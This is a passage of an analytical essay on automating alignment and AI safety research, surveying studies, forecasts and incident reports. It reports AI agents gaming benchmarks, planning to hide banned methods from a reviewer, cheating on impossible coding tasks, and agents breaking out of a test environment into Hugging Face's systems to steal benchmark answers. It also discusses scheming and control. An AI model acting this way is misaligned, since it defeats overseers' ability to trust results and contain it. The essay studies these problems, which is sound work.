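Online access is a better explanation. In these studies, AI took over conversations with people who were already at a screen and willing to type or talk. The connection can also be by phone, as with the AI interviewer described in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025). The interviewer's first version sometimes stuttered or paused while the respondent was also waiting, and respondents found the second version more natural. Researchers had already been using web forms to ask fixed questions for decades, and language models added the ability to follow up on unexpected answers.

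Access alone isn't enough, though. Recruitment through Prolific happens entirely online, but it still delayed the German study because people had to decide to take part. Most of these studies also paid participants, so they provide little evidence about people who have reasons to refuse, such as a patient's grieving family or an official involved in negotiations over AI governance. To separate the effects of access and willingness, researchers could have AI and human interviewers approach the same reluctant group through the same channel and compare how many people agree to talk to each.

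## Alignment experiments run by AI

Alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as intended, avoids most of the delays of studying human participants. A researcher can ask an AI model a question ten thousand times overnight without recruiting anyone. The models, training data, code, transcripts and earlier papers are nearly all digital files, so if digital inputs were all that mattered, AI would automate tasks early throughout the field.

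Joe Carlsmith expects automation to be more uneven. He divides research into three kinds by how easy it is to evaluate: work that aims to improve a measured number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research.

Lowering the rate at which a model agrees with users' false claims means improving a number that anyone can check. Testing whether good behaviour learned on easy problems carries over to hard ones is ordinary empirical science. Researchers have to design the experiment well and interpret the results, but further experiments can test the predictions that follow from their interpretation. Deciding whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe to deploy is conceptual research, because people have to reach a view before any result can show who was right.

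Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it took a great deal of thought, because it made predictions that astronomers could test. A question can also stop being conceptual when it becomes testable, as happened with some ideas about AI systems deceiving their developers once models were capable enough to experiment on.

### A problem with a number to improve

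If AI systems become smarter than people, people will have to supervise work whose mistakes they can't always spot. Earlier in 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a small-scale version of this problem to a team of AI agents working as alignment researchers (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). A small, weak model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, and was often wrong. The agents had to use its judgements to train a larger, stronger model to judge well.

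Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

(*T* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *C* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, and *T* is its accuracy when trained with the method being tested. If *W* is 60%, *C* is 80% and *T* is 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap between *W* and *C*.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic, the agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they worked many more hours than two people can in a week, but 800 hours of expert labour would have cost far more than $18,000.

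The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they didn't need the weak model's judgements. On programming questions, they just ran the code. They recovered some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

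The honest methods carried over only partly. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but not programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough. They conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game.

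### Ten failures and how far agents reduced them

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten kinds of misbehaviour to fix, working one at a time on small open models. Their August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---:|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
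| Deception | Says something it "knows" to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
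| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The gap is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. A method that raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8 closes 60% of it. The researchers combined the three to five benchmark scores for each failure with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero overall.

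For deception, the agents worked on Gemma-2-2B, which answers plain factual questions correctly but may contradict itself under pressure. The benchmark, MASK, establishes what a model believes and then tests whether it will say otherwise. The research went as follows:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote up existing methods as recipes.
2. Five other agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, read these recipes. Each chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results.
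3. Another copy of Claude checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as using benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained Gemma for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate evaluator scored the result. The agents compared scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The winning method collected Gemma's answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers under pressure. Some training prompts included a false statement, for example about a country's capital, while others were identical except that the statement was true. Gemma therefore had to learn to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything.

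For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced almost every failure in audits with Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. Beating an untrained model is a fairly weak test, but these results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned quirks of the benchmarks.

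For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%.

This mostly compares the best of roughly 150 attempts by the agents with proposals that the researchers couldn't test and revise. The best human proposal for deception had the same core idea as the agents' winning method, which suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from refining ideas rather than having better ones. But refining ideas quickly and cheaply is a large part of this kind of research, and an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

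Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's proposal did about as well as thirty in which agents chose their own direction. But in the earlier study, giving each agent a different broad direction had helped considerably, because agents left to themselves converged on a few approaches. A broad direction leaves agents room to find something that works. Wen and colleagues found that many specific ideas Claude wrote in advance sounded principled but failed when tried.

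The study also tested a leading model, using Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and hadn't yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve that audit score, so the audit was no longer an unseen test.

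### What people supplied

The agents came close to fully automating the search for a training method, since nobody had to redo their work. But people had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it. They read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that it measured the intended behaviour. They also chose models with room to improve, wrote the rules and hid the final tests.

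Some of these tasks seem harder to automate. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of how people and agents create benchmarks together, reports that people still play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Agents were also poor at locating hacks, where a system has gamed its score. Chen and colleagues did this kind of work for their agents, deciding what to measure and noticing when the measurement had gone wrong.

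The agents needed supervision too. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of it was resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents planned how to hide a banned method from the reviewer. None of the detected cheating made it into the reported results. The monitor used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, so it may have missed cheating that Opus 4.8 is bad at recognizing.

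### What a high score leaves open

A benchmark makes a safety task easy to automate, but an agent can raise the score just as easily if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. Tests in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a revised version of the August study, show how much a benchmark score can differ from what it is meant to measure.

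In one experiment, agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark instead of several. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). The first result alone would have made the problem look mostly solved.

Using several benchmarks helped, but only up to a point. For deception, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, on a scale where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7, so the higher benchmark scores between the middle and the top came with no visible improvement in the audit. A method near the bottom had a slightly positive benchmark score but scored 8.1 in the audit, worse than the untrained model.

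A model can also score well on safety by becoming less useful. In a week-long run on a larger model, GLM-4-32B, agents produced a version that scored 48 on a combined measure of ten failures, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests too often. The best version they accepted scored less than 22. The researchers had expected this problem and measured it, but such checks work only for side effects that somebody has thought of.

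Even the expected side effects were hard to rule out. For all ten failures, the winning methods made the small models worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. These losses passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues first wrote that the methods preserve general capability, then changed this to "largely" preserve in the revised version.

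Mathematicians can check a formal statement against an agreed conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has a definition of honesty that would let a reader check an honesty benchmark in the same way.

### How a safety assessment could mislead without sabotage

The broadest objection to automating this field comes from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to make the next one safe. They argue that it could fail even if every agent is trying to help:

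1. Before deploying a new model, developers need an accurate estimate of the chance that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Making that estimate involves tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Agents that learn from human judgement will make mistakes on these tasks that people overlook, and the mistakes will be harder to find than those in human research.
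4. Developers can't rely on trial and error to expose the mistakes, because the error might come to light only after they have deployed a dangerous model.
5. The research could therefore produce a convincing assessment that a model is safe when it is not.

The second premise is the easiest to accept. Developers can't safely give a model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they study substitutes such as honesty tests and deliberately flawed models. Someone then has to judge how well these results apply to a situation nobody has observed.

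Someone also has to combine the results, which can go badly wrong even when each one is sound. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model isn't scheming, and each had a 20% chance of missing scheming if it was there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being false, and would all miss scheming if it is. The chance that all ten would miss it is then at least 5%, even though each paper's own chance of missing it may still be 20%.

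Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to share more of these errors than people do, because copies of a model have the same weights and training. They also expect agents to make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Training agents to win human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also produce more research than people can read carefully, and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow.

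There is less evidence that AI's errors will be harder to find than that AI makes errors. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, but evaluators caught it. The tricks in the weak-to-strong study are better evidence because the test designers hadn't foreseen any of them, although they did find them afterwards. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra reported cut-off answers as a research finding, which is closer to the kind of honest error that the argument is about.

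Human researchers share false assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Physics could be wrong for decades without serious harm. The argument therefore depends on its fourth premise, that an error lasting that long in alignment might cause serious harm. This premise is much more plausible for a system that could seize power than for one that flatters its users.

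### Remedies and the best reply

Bowkis and colleagues discuss training agents on tasks that people can check, then relying on the skill to carry over to related tasks that people judge badly. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the agent will learn the wrong lesson, and people won't be able to tell because they can't judge the new tests.

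Developers could also use scalable oversight, which means giving people AI help to judge work they couldn't judge alone. In a debate, for example, two agents argue opposite sides until a person has to settle only one small point. This suits an argument in which each step follows from the one before. But a safety assessment draws on many uncertain and overlapping pieces of evidence, and existing methods offer no good way to combine the separate judgements.

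Carlsmith gives the best reply. He asks people to judge research by agents about as good as the top human experts, not by a superintelligence, which makes the task more like reviewing a colleague's paper. He thinks much of alignment research resembles biology or physics, where people have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. AI could automate empirical work like this first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest.

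AI agents could, for example, insert errors into philosophical arguments and measure which forms of AI assistance help reviewers find them. They could also study how a model's behaviour on tasks people can check relates to its behaviour on harder ones, and do far more interpretability research, which examines a model's internals for signs of its goals. Carlsmith therefore thinks the main obstacle to automating conceptual research may be a very large amount of empirical work.

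Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments. In one, some agents would hide errors in a collection of papers and others would search for them. The experimenters would know where the errors are, so a program could count how many the searchers find. This would turn part of a conceptual task into one with a measurable score, which automated alignment researchers are good at improving.

This is a good reason to automate the empirical work, but it only partly answers the objection. Deliberately hidden errors are ones that somebody thought of, and the dangerous ones may be different. A reviewer can often confirm a flaw that an AI system points out, but not that there are no others. A scheming model could also behave well in the experiments, which is why Carlsmith gives priority to detecting scheming.

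Keeping alignment research at human speed is also risky, because safety work may fall behind if AI speeds up the development of more powerful models. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate alignment research and, if necessary, slow the development of more capable models.

| | Raising a deception score | Testing whether good behaviour carries over | Designing a benchmark | Judging whether a model is safe to deploy |
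|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: a model, papers and scores | Yes: models and test results | Mostly: models and earlier benchmarks | Mostly: papers and test results |
| Digital output | Yes: a trained model | Yes: results and an explanation | Yes: test questions and scoring rules | Yes: an estimate of the risk |
| Automatic checking | Yes, for the score | Partly: new experiments can test the explanation | Little: a program can't tell whether it measures the right thing | Very little |
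| Accessible context | Nearly all, by design | Mostly | Partly: people's aims are hard to write down | Partly: shared assumptions may go unnoticed |
| New data gathering | None beyond running the model | None beyond running the models | None beyond trying it on models | Some is needed, but may be unsafe to collect |
| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Nearly all of it on small models | Runs experiments that people set up | Helps; people supply many of the main ideas | Supplies evidence; people decide |

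The entry on data gathering for deployment decisions is unusual. No existing file contains the answer, as with the question about Baltimore's open windows. A survey team can answer that question by asking residents, but to get the data for a deployment decision, developers would have to give the model a real opportunity to do serious harm.

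## The likely order for safety work

Besides training and testing models, people who work on safety inspect data centres, question staff after incidents, negotiate standards for companies and governments, and run trials to find out whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology. Of these tasks, AI will probably automate running existing evaluations first and negotiating standards last. Alignment theory is the hardest to place. It would come early if AI first automates tasks whose inputs are already digital, but most of it would come late under Wei's rival explanation, that AI first automates work that is easy to check.

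### Evaluations, interpretability and theory

*We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, a 2025 post by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, distinguishes using AI to carry out procedures that people have designed from using it to do the research that leads to new ones. The author thought many procedures were ready for automation, but doubted that AI could yet do the research.

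An evaluation gives a model tasks and scores its behaviour, for example to find out whether it can break into a computer network. Once people have written the tasks and scoring rules, an agent can run the model, collect the answers, repeat crashed runs and draft a report. Using AI to write simple question-and-answer tests was already normal by 2025. The author expected agents to build complex simulated environments next, while people still decided which dangers to test for. That division of work still looks right, since METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them clearly useful.

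Interpretability has a similar split. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, separates a model's internal activity into "features" that each respond to a particular kind of text. An agent can collect the passages that activate a feature, propose a label such as "legal citations", and check the label on new passages. It can also retrain the autoencoder with different settings and compare the results. Inventing a new way to study a model's internals is much harder to automate, partly because researchers have struggled to agree on how to judge such methods.

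Alignment theory studies general questions, such as what it would take for an AI system to accept correction even when that conflicts with its goals. Some of the work is proving theorems about idealized agents, which AI should be able to do early. A proof checker can confirm these theorems, but not that the idealized agents resemble any real AI system.

| | Running an existing evaluation | Interpretability experiments | Alignment theory |
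|---|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Yes: a model and test tasks | Yes: a model's internal activity | Yes: papers and arguments |
| Digital output | Yes: scores and transcripts | Yes: labels, measurements and a write-up | Yes: a proof or an argument |
| Automatic checking | Largely, though a model may behave differently if it recognizes the test | Partly: changing a feature should change the model's output | Yes for formal proofs; very little for the assumptions behind them |
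| Accessible context | Mostly | Mostly, though failed methods often go unpublished | Partly: many intuitions are unwritten |
| New data gathering | None beyond running the model | None beyond running the model | None |
| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Most of it, for tests that people have designed | Labels features and tries variations; people supply most new methods | Can prove some stated theorems; people judge the ideas |

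### A forecast with seven factors

A forecast posted in January 2026 ranks ten areas of AI research by how soon AI will make progress in them ten times faster. Five are safety research: interpretability, alignment theory, scalable oversight, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a model that is working against its developers. The other five improve capabilities: pre-training, post-training, data generation, agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and act), and the efficiency of training and running models.

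A tenfold speed-up differs from automation because people could still be doing essential parts of the work. The forecast also gives an order but no dates.

Each area has a rating from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 is the most favourable to a speed-up. Its score is the weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × rating) / 8.6

where 8.6 is the total of the weights. These are the weights, with the average rating for each half:

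| Factor | Weight | Five safety areas | Five capabilities areas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 |
| Company incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 |
| Low risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 |
| Data availability | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 |

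The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas average 6.45, so the author expects most capabilities research to speed up first. The main exception is pre-training, which scores only 5.37 because it needs so much compute.

These scores combine one person's judgement with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The author spent about a week on the forecast and read samples of papers from each area. The author's judgement counted for five-eighths of each score, and the three models' ratings counted for the rest. The scores are given to two decimal places but are far less precise than that.

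The result depends heavily on feedback quality, meaning how clearly researchers can tell success from failure. Feedback quality contributes 1.18 points to the capabilities areas' 1.24-point lead, their greater need for compute subtracts 1.05, and smaller factors account for the rest. Leaving out feedback quality reduces the lead to 0.08, which is too small to mean anything. The forecast is therefore mostly a numerical version of the argument that AI does best where results are easy to check.

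### Giving data more weight

Data availability is the closest of the seven factors to digital inputs, but it has a weight of only 0.2 out of 8.6, or about 2%. A supporter of the prediction would give it much more. Raising it to 2.5, equal to feedback quality, raises the total weight to 10.9. Interpretability's weighted ratings originally add up to 47.58 and its data rating is 4.88, so its new score is

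(47.58 + 2.3 × 4.88) / 10.9 = 5.39

The same calculation for the other areas gives:

| Area | Data rating | Original score | Score with more weight on data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluations | 4.12 | 5.93 | 5.55 |
| AI control | 2.00 | 5.78 | 4.98 |
| Interpretability | 4.88 | 5.53 | 5.39 |
| Scalable oversight | 2.25 | 4.76 | 4.23 |
| Alignment theory | 3.00 | 4.04 | 3.82 |
| Safety average | 3.25 | 5.21 | 4.79 |
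| Capabilities average | 6.80 | 6.45 | 6.52 |

Among the safety areas, interpretability moves ahead of AI control, while evaluations stay first and alignment theory stays last. The gap between capabilities and safety grows from 1.24 to about 1.73. Pre-training's score rises to 5.87, so every capabilities area now ranks above every safety area.

The data rating measures the volume of papers and public code in an area. That volume is only a proxy for whether the area's inputs are files, so this order is not the one that digital inputs predict. AI control has a rating of 2.00 because researchers have published little about it, even though they do nearly all of it on computers.

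A rating for digital form itself would be about the same in all ten areas. If it were identical, the order would be the same as in January at any weight, and at a weight of 2.5 the capabilities areas' lead would shrink to 0.91 instead of growing. Digital form can't affect the order within AI research, but the amount of past work might, since models learn from it.

Whole fields are also too broad to rank reliably. The forecast, published months before AI proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, gives alignment theory a feedback rating of 1.38. That seems fair for arguments about what an AI system should value, but proving a stated theorem should be rated closer to the 9.12 that training efficiency gets. With that one change, the theorem-proving part of alignment theory would score 6.29, higher than any of the safety areas.

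### A ranking that puts oversight first

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, another post from 2026, ranks ten safety fields using only feedback quality and the incentive for AI companies to automate the work. Its standard is closer to full automation, with AI running the whole research process and people doing little or nothing. Five of its fields roughly match the safety areas in the January forecast:

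| Field | January place, of 5 | January feedback, of 10 | Place in second ranking, of 10 | Feedback, of 5 | Company incentive, of 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluations | 1 | 3.62 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| AI control | 2 | 4.38 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 3 | 3.88 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Scalable oversight | 4 | 3.88 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Alignment theory | 5 | 1.38 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Both authors rank theory at or near the bottom, but they agree on little else. They even disagree about how easy interpretability research is to check. The second author has in mind methods for steering a model, where a researcher changes its internal activity and sees whether its output changes as expected. These methods do give quick feedback, but the author concedes that new methods would probably need human insight, which is a good reason to rate the field as a whole lower.

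Scalable oversight comes first because companies need it to trust AI with everything else. The author admits that this may be circular, since companies might need good oversight before they could automate oversight research. Adding the two scores would put interpretability first, with 9 points to scalable oversight's 8. The author originally ranked interpretability first, before reading more of Anthropic's research.

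Company incentive is a reasonable factor to include, because companies choose what to train their models for and what tools to build. But it can cause a field to be automated early only if AI can do the work. Evaluations get 4 out of 5 for incentive but rank sixth, because the author thinks designing them takes ideas that models don't yet have. The January author probably ranks them first because of the engineering involved in building and running them. Both could be right if they mean different tasks by "evaluations".

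### Whether the fields will be automated separately

A commenter on the second ranking doubts that there will be much of an order. The commenter thinks models already have enough technical knowledge for every field but lack a general ability to explore open-ended questions. Once they have that ability, all the fields will be automated at about the same time. The ranking's author replies that models will learn some research skills, such as implementing and reviewing experiments, before others. Fields that rely more on those skills would be automated first, though the rest might follow soon after.

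The evidence so far supports the author's claim about skills. OpenAI's agents are far better at checking training runs than at complex inference coding, even though both belong to the same kind of research. But this doesn't show that whole fields will be automated at different times. Every field involves some routine coding and some decisions about what is worth testing. If those decisions are the last thing AI learns to make, it might finish automating interpretability and alignment theory within months of each other. The rankings would then mostly describe how much AI helps each field before that point.

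A commenter also argues that safety research will speed up earlier than the January forecast implies. Capabilities researchers ultimately have to measure capability, and the obvious way to test whether a model can do week-long tasks is to give it some, so each result takes a long time to arrive. Safety researchers already use substitutes for directly testing whether a model would seize power, and many of these are short. AI agents that do well for hours but fail over months might therefore help safety research more than capabilities research.

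This would matter most in a period when agents are good at short tasks and poor at long ones. The January forecast doesn't account for it, since its task-length ratings for safety and capabilities are almost equal. But changing those ratings alone couldn't reverse the result, because capabilities would still lead by 0.19 even if every safety area were rated 10 and every capabilities area 1.

The commenter later suggested that the point belongs under feedback quality. It is stronger there, but the average feedback rating for capabilities would have to fall from 7.50 to about 3.2 to remove the lead. A drop that large is hard to believe, because the argument doesn't apply to making training cheaper, and pre-training already has a good, quick measure in how well a model predicts text.

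### Trials, inspections, interviews and negotiations

Even if a single general ability automated all research done in files, some safety work, such as trials with novices, would still have to wait for people or for permission to enter a building. In one such trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

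Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. AI could have prepared much of the paperwork and analysis. But if the project took 52 weeks and AI had removed everything except the eight weeks in the laboratory, it would have been only 6.5 times faster. The actual speedup would have been smaller, because an ethics committee still had to approve the study and participants had to sign up.

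These trials are still necessary despite faster digital evaluations. AI now outperforms experts on most biology benchmarks, so METR argues that companies can no longer rely on benchmarks alone to rule out danger. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether people are interpreting the benchmark results correctly. Simulated novices couldn't replace real ones in these trials, for the same reason that simulated respondents can't replace real ones in surveys.

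Inspecting a data centre combines digital and physical work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that identifies AI training from measurements such as power use and network traffic. The software was 95% accurate across ten model designs when data centres cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Inspectors also cannot use one site's records to learn about chips that a government has hidden elsewhere.

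Inspectors can visit a site, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments could start doing this immediately if they allowed access. Ansari agrees that inspections are possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Once the cameras are producing digital footage, software can analyse it.

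Counting chips needs little judgement, and a machine could probably do it without a general-purpose robot. Getting permission to count them is harder, because a government may not want foreign inspectors near its most advanced models. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Secrecy could speed up the automation of these checks, as long as both sides trusted the equipment.

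Investigating an incident starts with far more files. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An AI system could sort through records of these actions much faster than a person. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that investigators get activity logs, the AI system's documentation, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases usually lack this material because companies contribute voluntarily and some of it is sensitive.

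*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 experts, shows that to describe an agent fully, a company may have to supply its memory, permissions, software versions, connections to other agents, and the messages they exchanged. Even a very capable AI investigator can read these records only if the company saved them at the time.

Even complete records may not explain what people at OpenAI were thinking. At least a week passed between the first sign of trouble in July and the company's discovery that its own models were responsible. Logs might show when a warning appeared, but staff would have to say whether they saw it and why they did nothing. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to interview staff as well as read transcripts, rerun the models and search the training data. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is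 getting harder* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the July incident.

AI can already interview paid volunteers competently. But an employee who might lose a job or face a lawsuit may not want to confide in a model, particularly one made by the company under investigation. Human interviewers have trouble with such employees too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviews a simple way to look for violations of an agreement, with plenty of precedent. But they can't say how well interviews work, because that depends on how well the people involved can lie.

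Setting standards is the clearest case of a task that remains difficult even when its documents are already digital. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. At that rate, training compute would grow tenfold in about 20 months, so the new threshold could soon need another revision.

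An AI system could calculate a better number and draft the amendment in minutes, but regulators would still have to adopt it. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* lists changing human norms and winning support inside companies among the things that AI may speed up very little. AI is already persuasive, so it might do more of the bargaining than this suggests, and both sides could authorize agents to negotiate for them. The agreement still wouldn't be binding until people with the authority to accept it did so.

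| | Trial with novices | Inspecting a data centre | Interviewing staff after an incident | Negotiating standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital input | Partly: plans, but not what participants do | Partly: declared chip counts and power records | Partly: logs and messages | Partly: drafts and evidence |
| Digital output | Yes: results and an analysis | Yes: a report | Yes: a transcript | Partly: a text, but not the commitment to follow it |
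| Automatic checking | Partly: fixed criteria for success | Partly: a program can compare the count with the declaration | Little: people may lie or misremember | Very little |
| Accessible context | Partly: some practical skills are hard to describe | Partly: an operator may hide chips | Partly: staff may hold things back | Partly: each side hides what it would accept |
| New data gathering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
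| How far AI does it in late 2026 | Can help with planning and analysis; people run it | Software can analyse records; people visit | Can search the logs; people question staff | Can draft and advise; people decide |

### Ways to make safety work easier to automate

The January forecaster wants safety researchers to change the order by preparing their work for AI. The main proposals are to document failed experiments, build benchmarks and write detailed project plans. Each could also help capabilities research, though not equally.

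Documentation would give AI more to learn from. Suppose a team builds a lie detector that works on a small model and fails on a larger one. If nobody publishes the failure, an agent may spend days repeating it. Notes and recorded discussions could also explain why the team gave up, which experiment logs usually leave out.

In the forecast, however, documentation would make little difference. Raising the data rating of all five safety areas to 10 would add only 0.16 to their average, because that rating has so little weight. This probably understates the benefit, since none of the seven factors measures whether AI can find the context it needs. The risk that documentation also speeds up capabilities work depends on what the notes contain. A record of a failed lie detector mainly helps safety researchers, while a record of training methods that made a model less capable would also save a capabilities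 team time.

Benchmarks are meant to improve feedback quality, the factor that matters most in the forecast. One extra point of feedback quality in every safety area would raise the areas' average by 0.29, nearly twice as much as perfect data would. Researchers could, for example, build models with known flaws and count how many of the flaws an agent finds, or have one agent attack a simulated system while another defends it. Automated alignment researchers have already improved a score quickly, but their results also show that a score from a single benchmark may mean little.

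A commenter on the Apollo post suggests protecting a benchmark by letting people and agents try to game the metric before anyone relies on it, keeping part of the test private, and having people check 1–2% of the results. These precautions are sensible, but they can't make an unclear goal measurable. For example, a benchmark for alignment theory could reward theorems without testing whether their assumptions hold.

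Benchmarks also carry the largest risk of helping capabilities research. A test of whether a model refuses to deceive users has fairly narrow uses, but a test of whether an agent can plan and carry out a month of safety research would also measure the general research ability that companies want for building stronger models, and could be used to train it. Giving safety teams better access to models and compute could offset some of this risk. The forecaster suggests that companies let these teams use a new model for a month before anyone applies it to capabilities, and commit a share of their compute to automated safety research.

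Project plans are the safest of the three proposals, because a plan to test one monitoring method would do little to help someone make models more capable. The Apollo researcher recommends writing many such plans in advance, especially for projects that agents can run in parallel. It's less clear how much the plans would help. Researchers' proposals didn't help the agents that Chen and colleagues tested, but those agents already had a benchmark to improve. Plans may be more useful when the hard part is turning a promising idea into a usable experiment, which the models in Epoch AI's tests had trouble doing.

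People who build tools for automated safety research take the risk seriously. One commenter on the Apollo post had kept a startup proposal private because capabilities researchers might use it too. Another worried that automating experiments without the theory behind them could start a cycle of AI improving itself before anyone knew how to keep the result safe, and thought automated interpretability was especially likely to do this. The best reply is that companies are automating capabilities research anyway, so safety researchers who hold back mostly slow themselves down. This argument is more convincing for plans and records of failed safety experiments than for a powerful new research agent, which could add a lot to what the companies already have.

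These proposals would do little for work that depends on people or physical access, so that work needs to start early. METR thinks the main obstacle to more laboratory trials is a shortage of people who can run them, and wants permanent teams to do so. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep the records an investigator would need, and to start before any incident happens. Ansari cites an estimate that chips measuring their own use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and then another 4 years before enough of them are in data centres.
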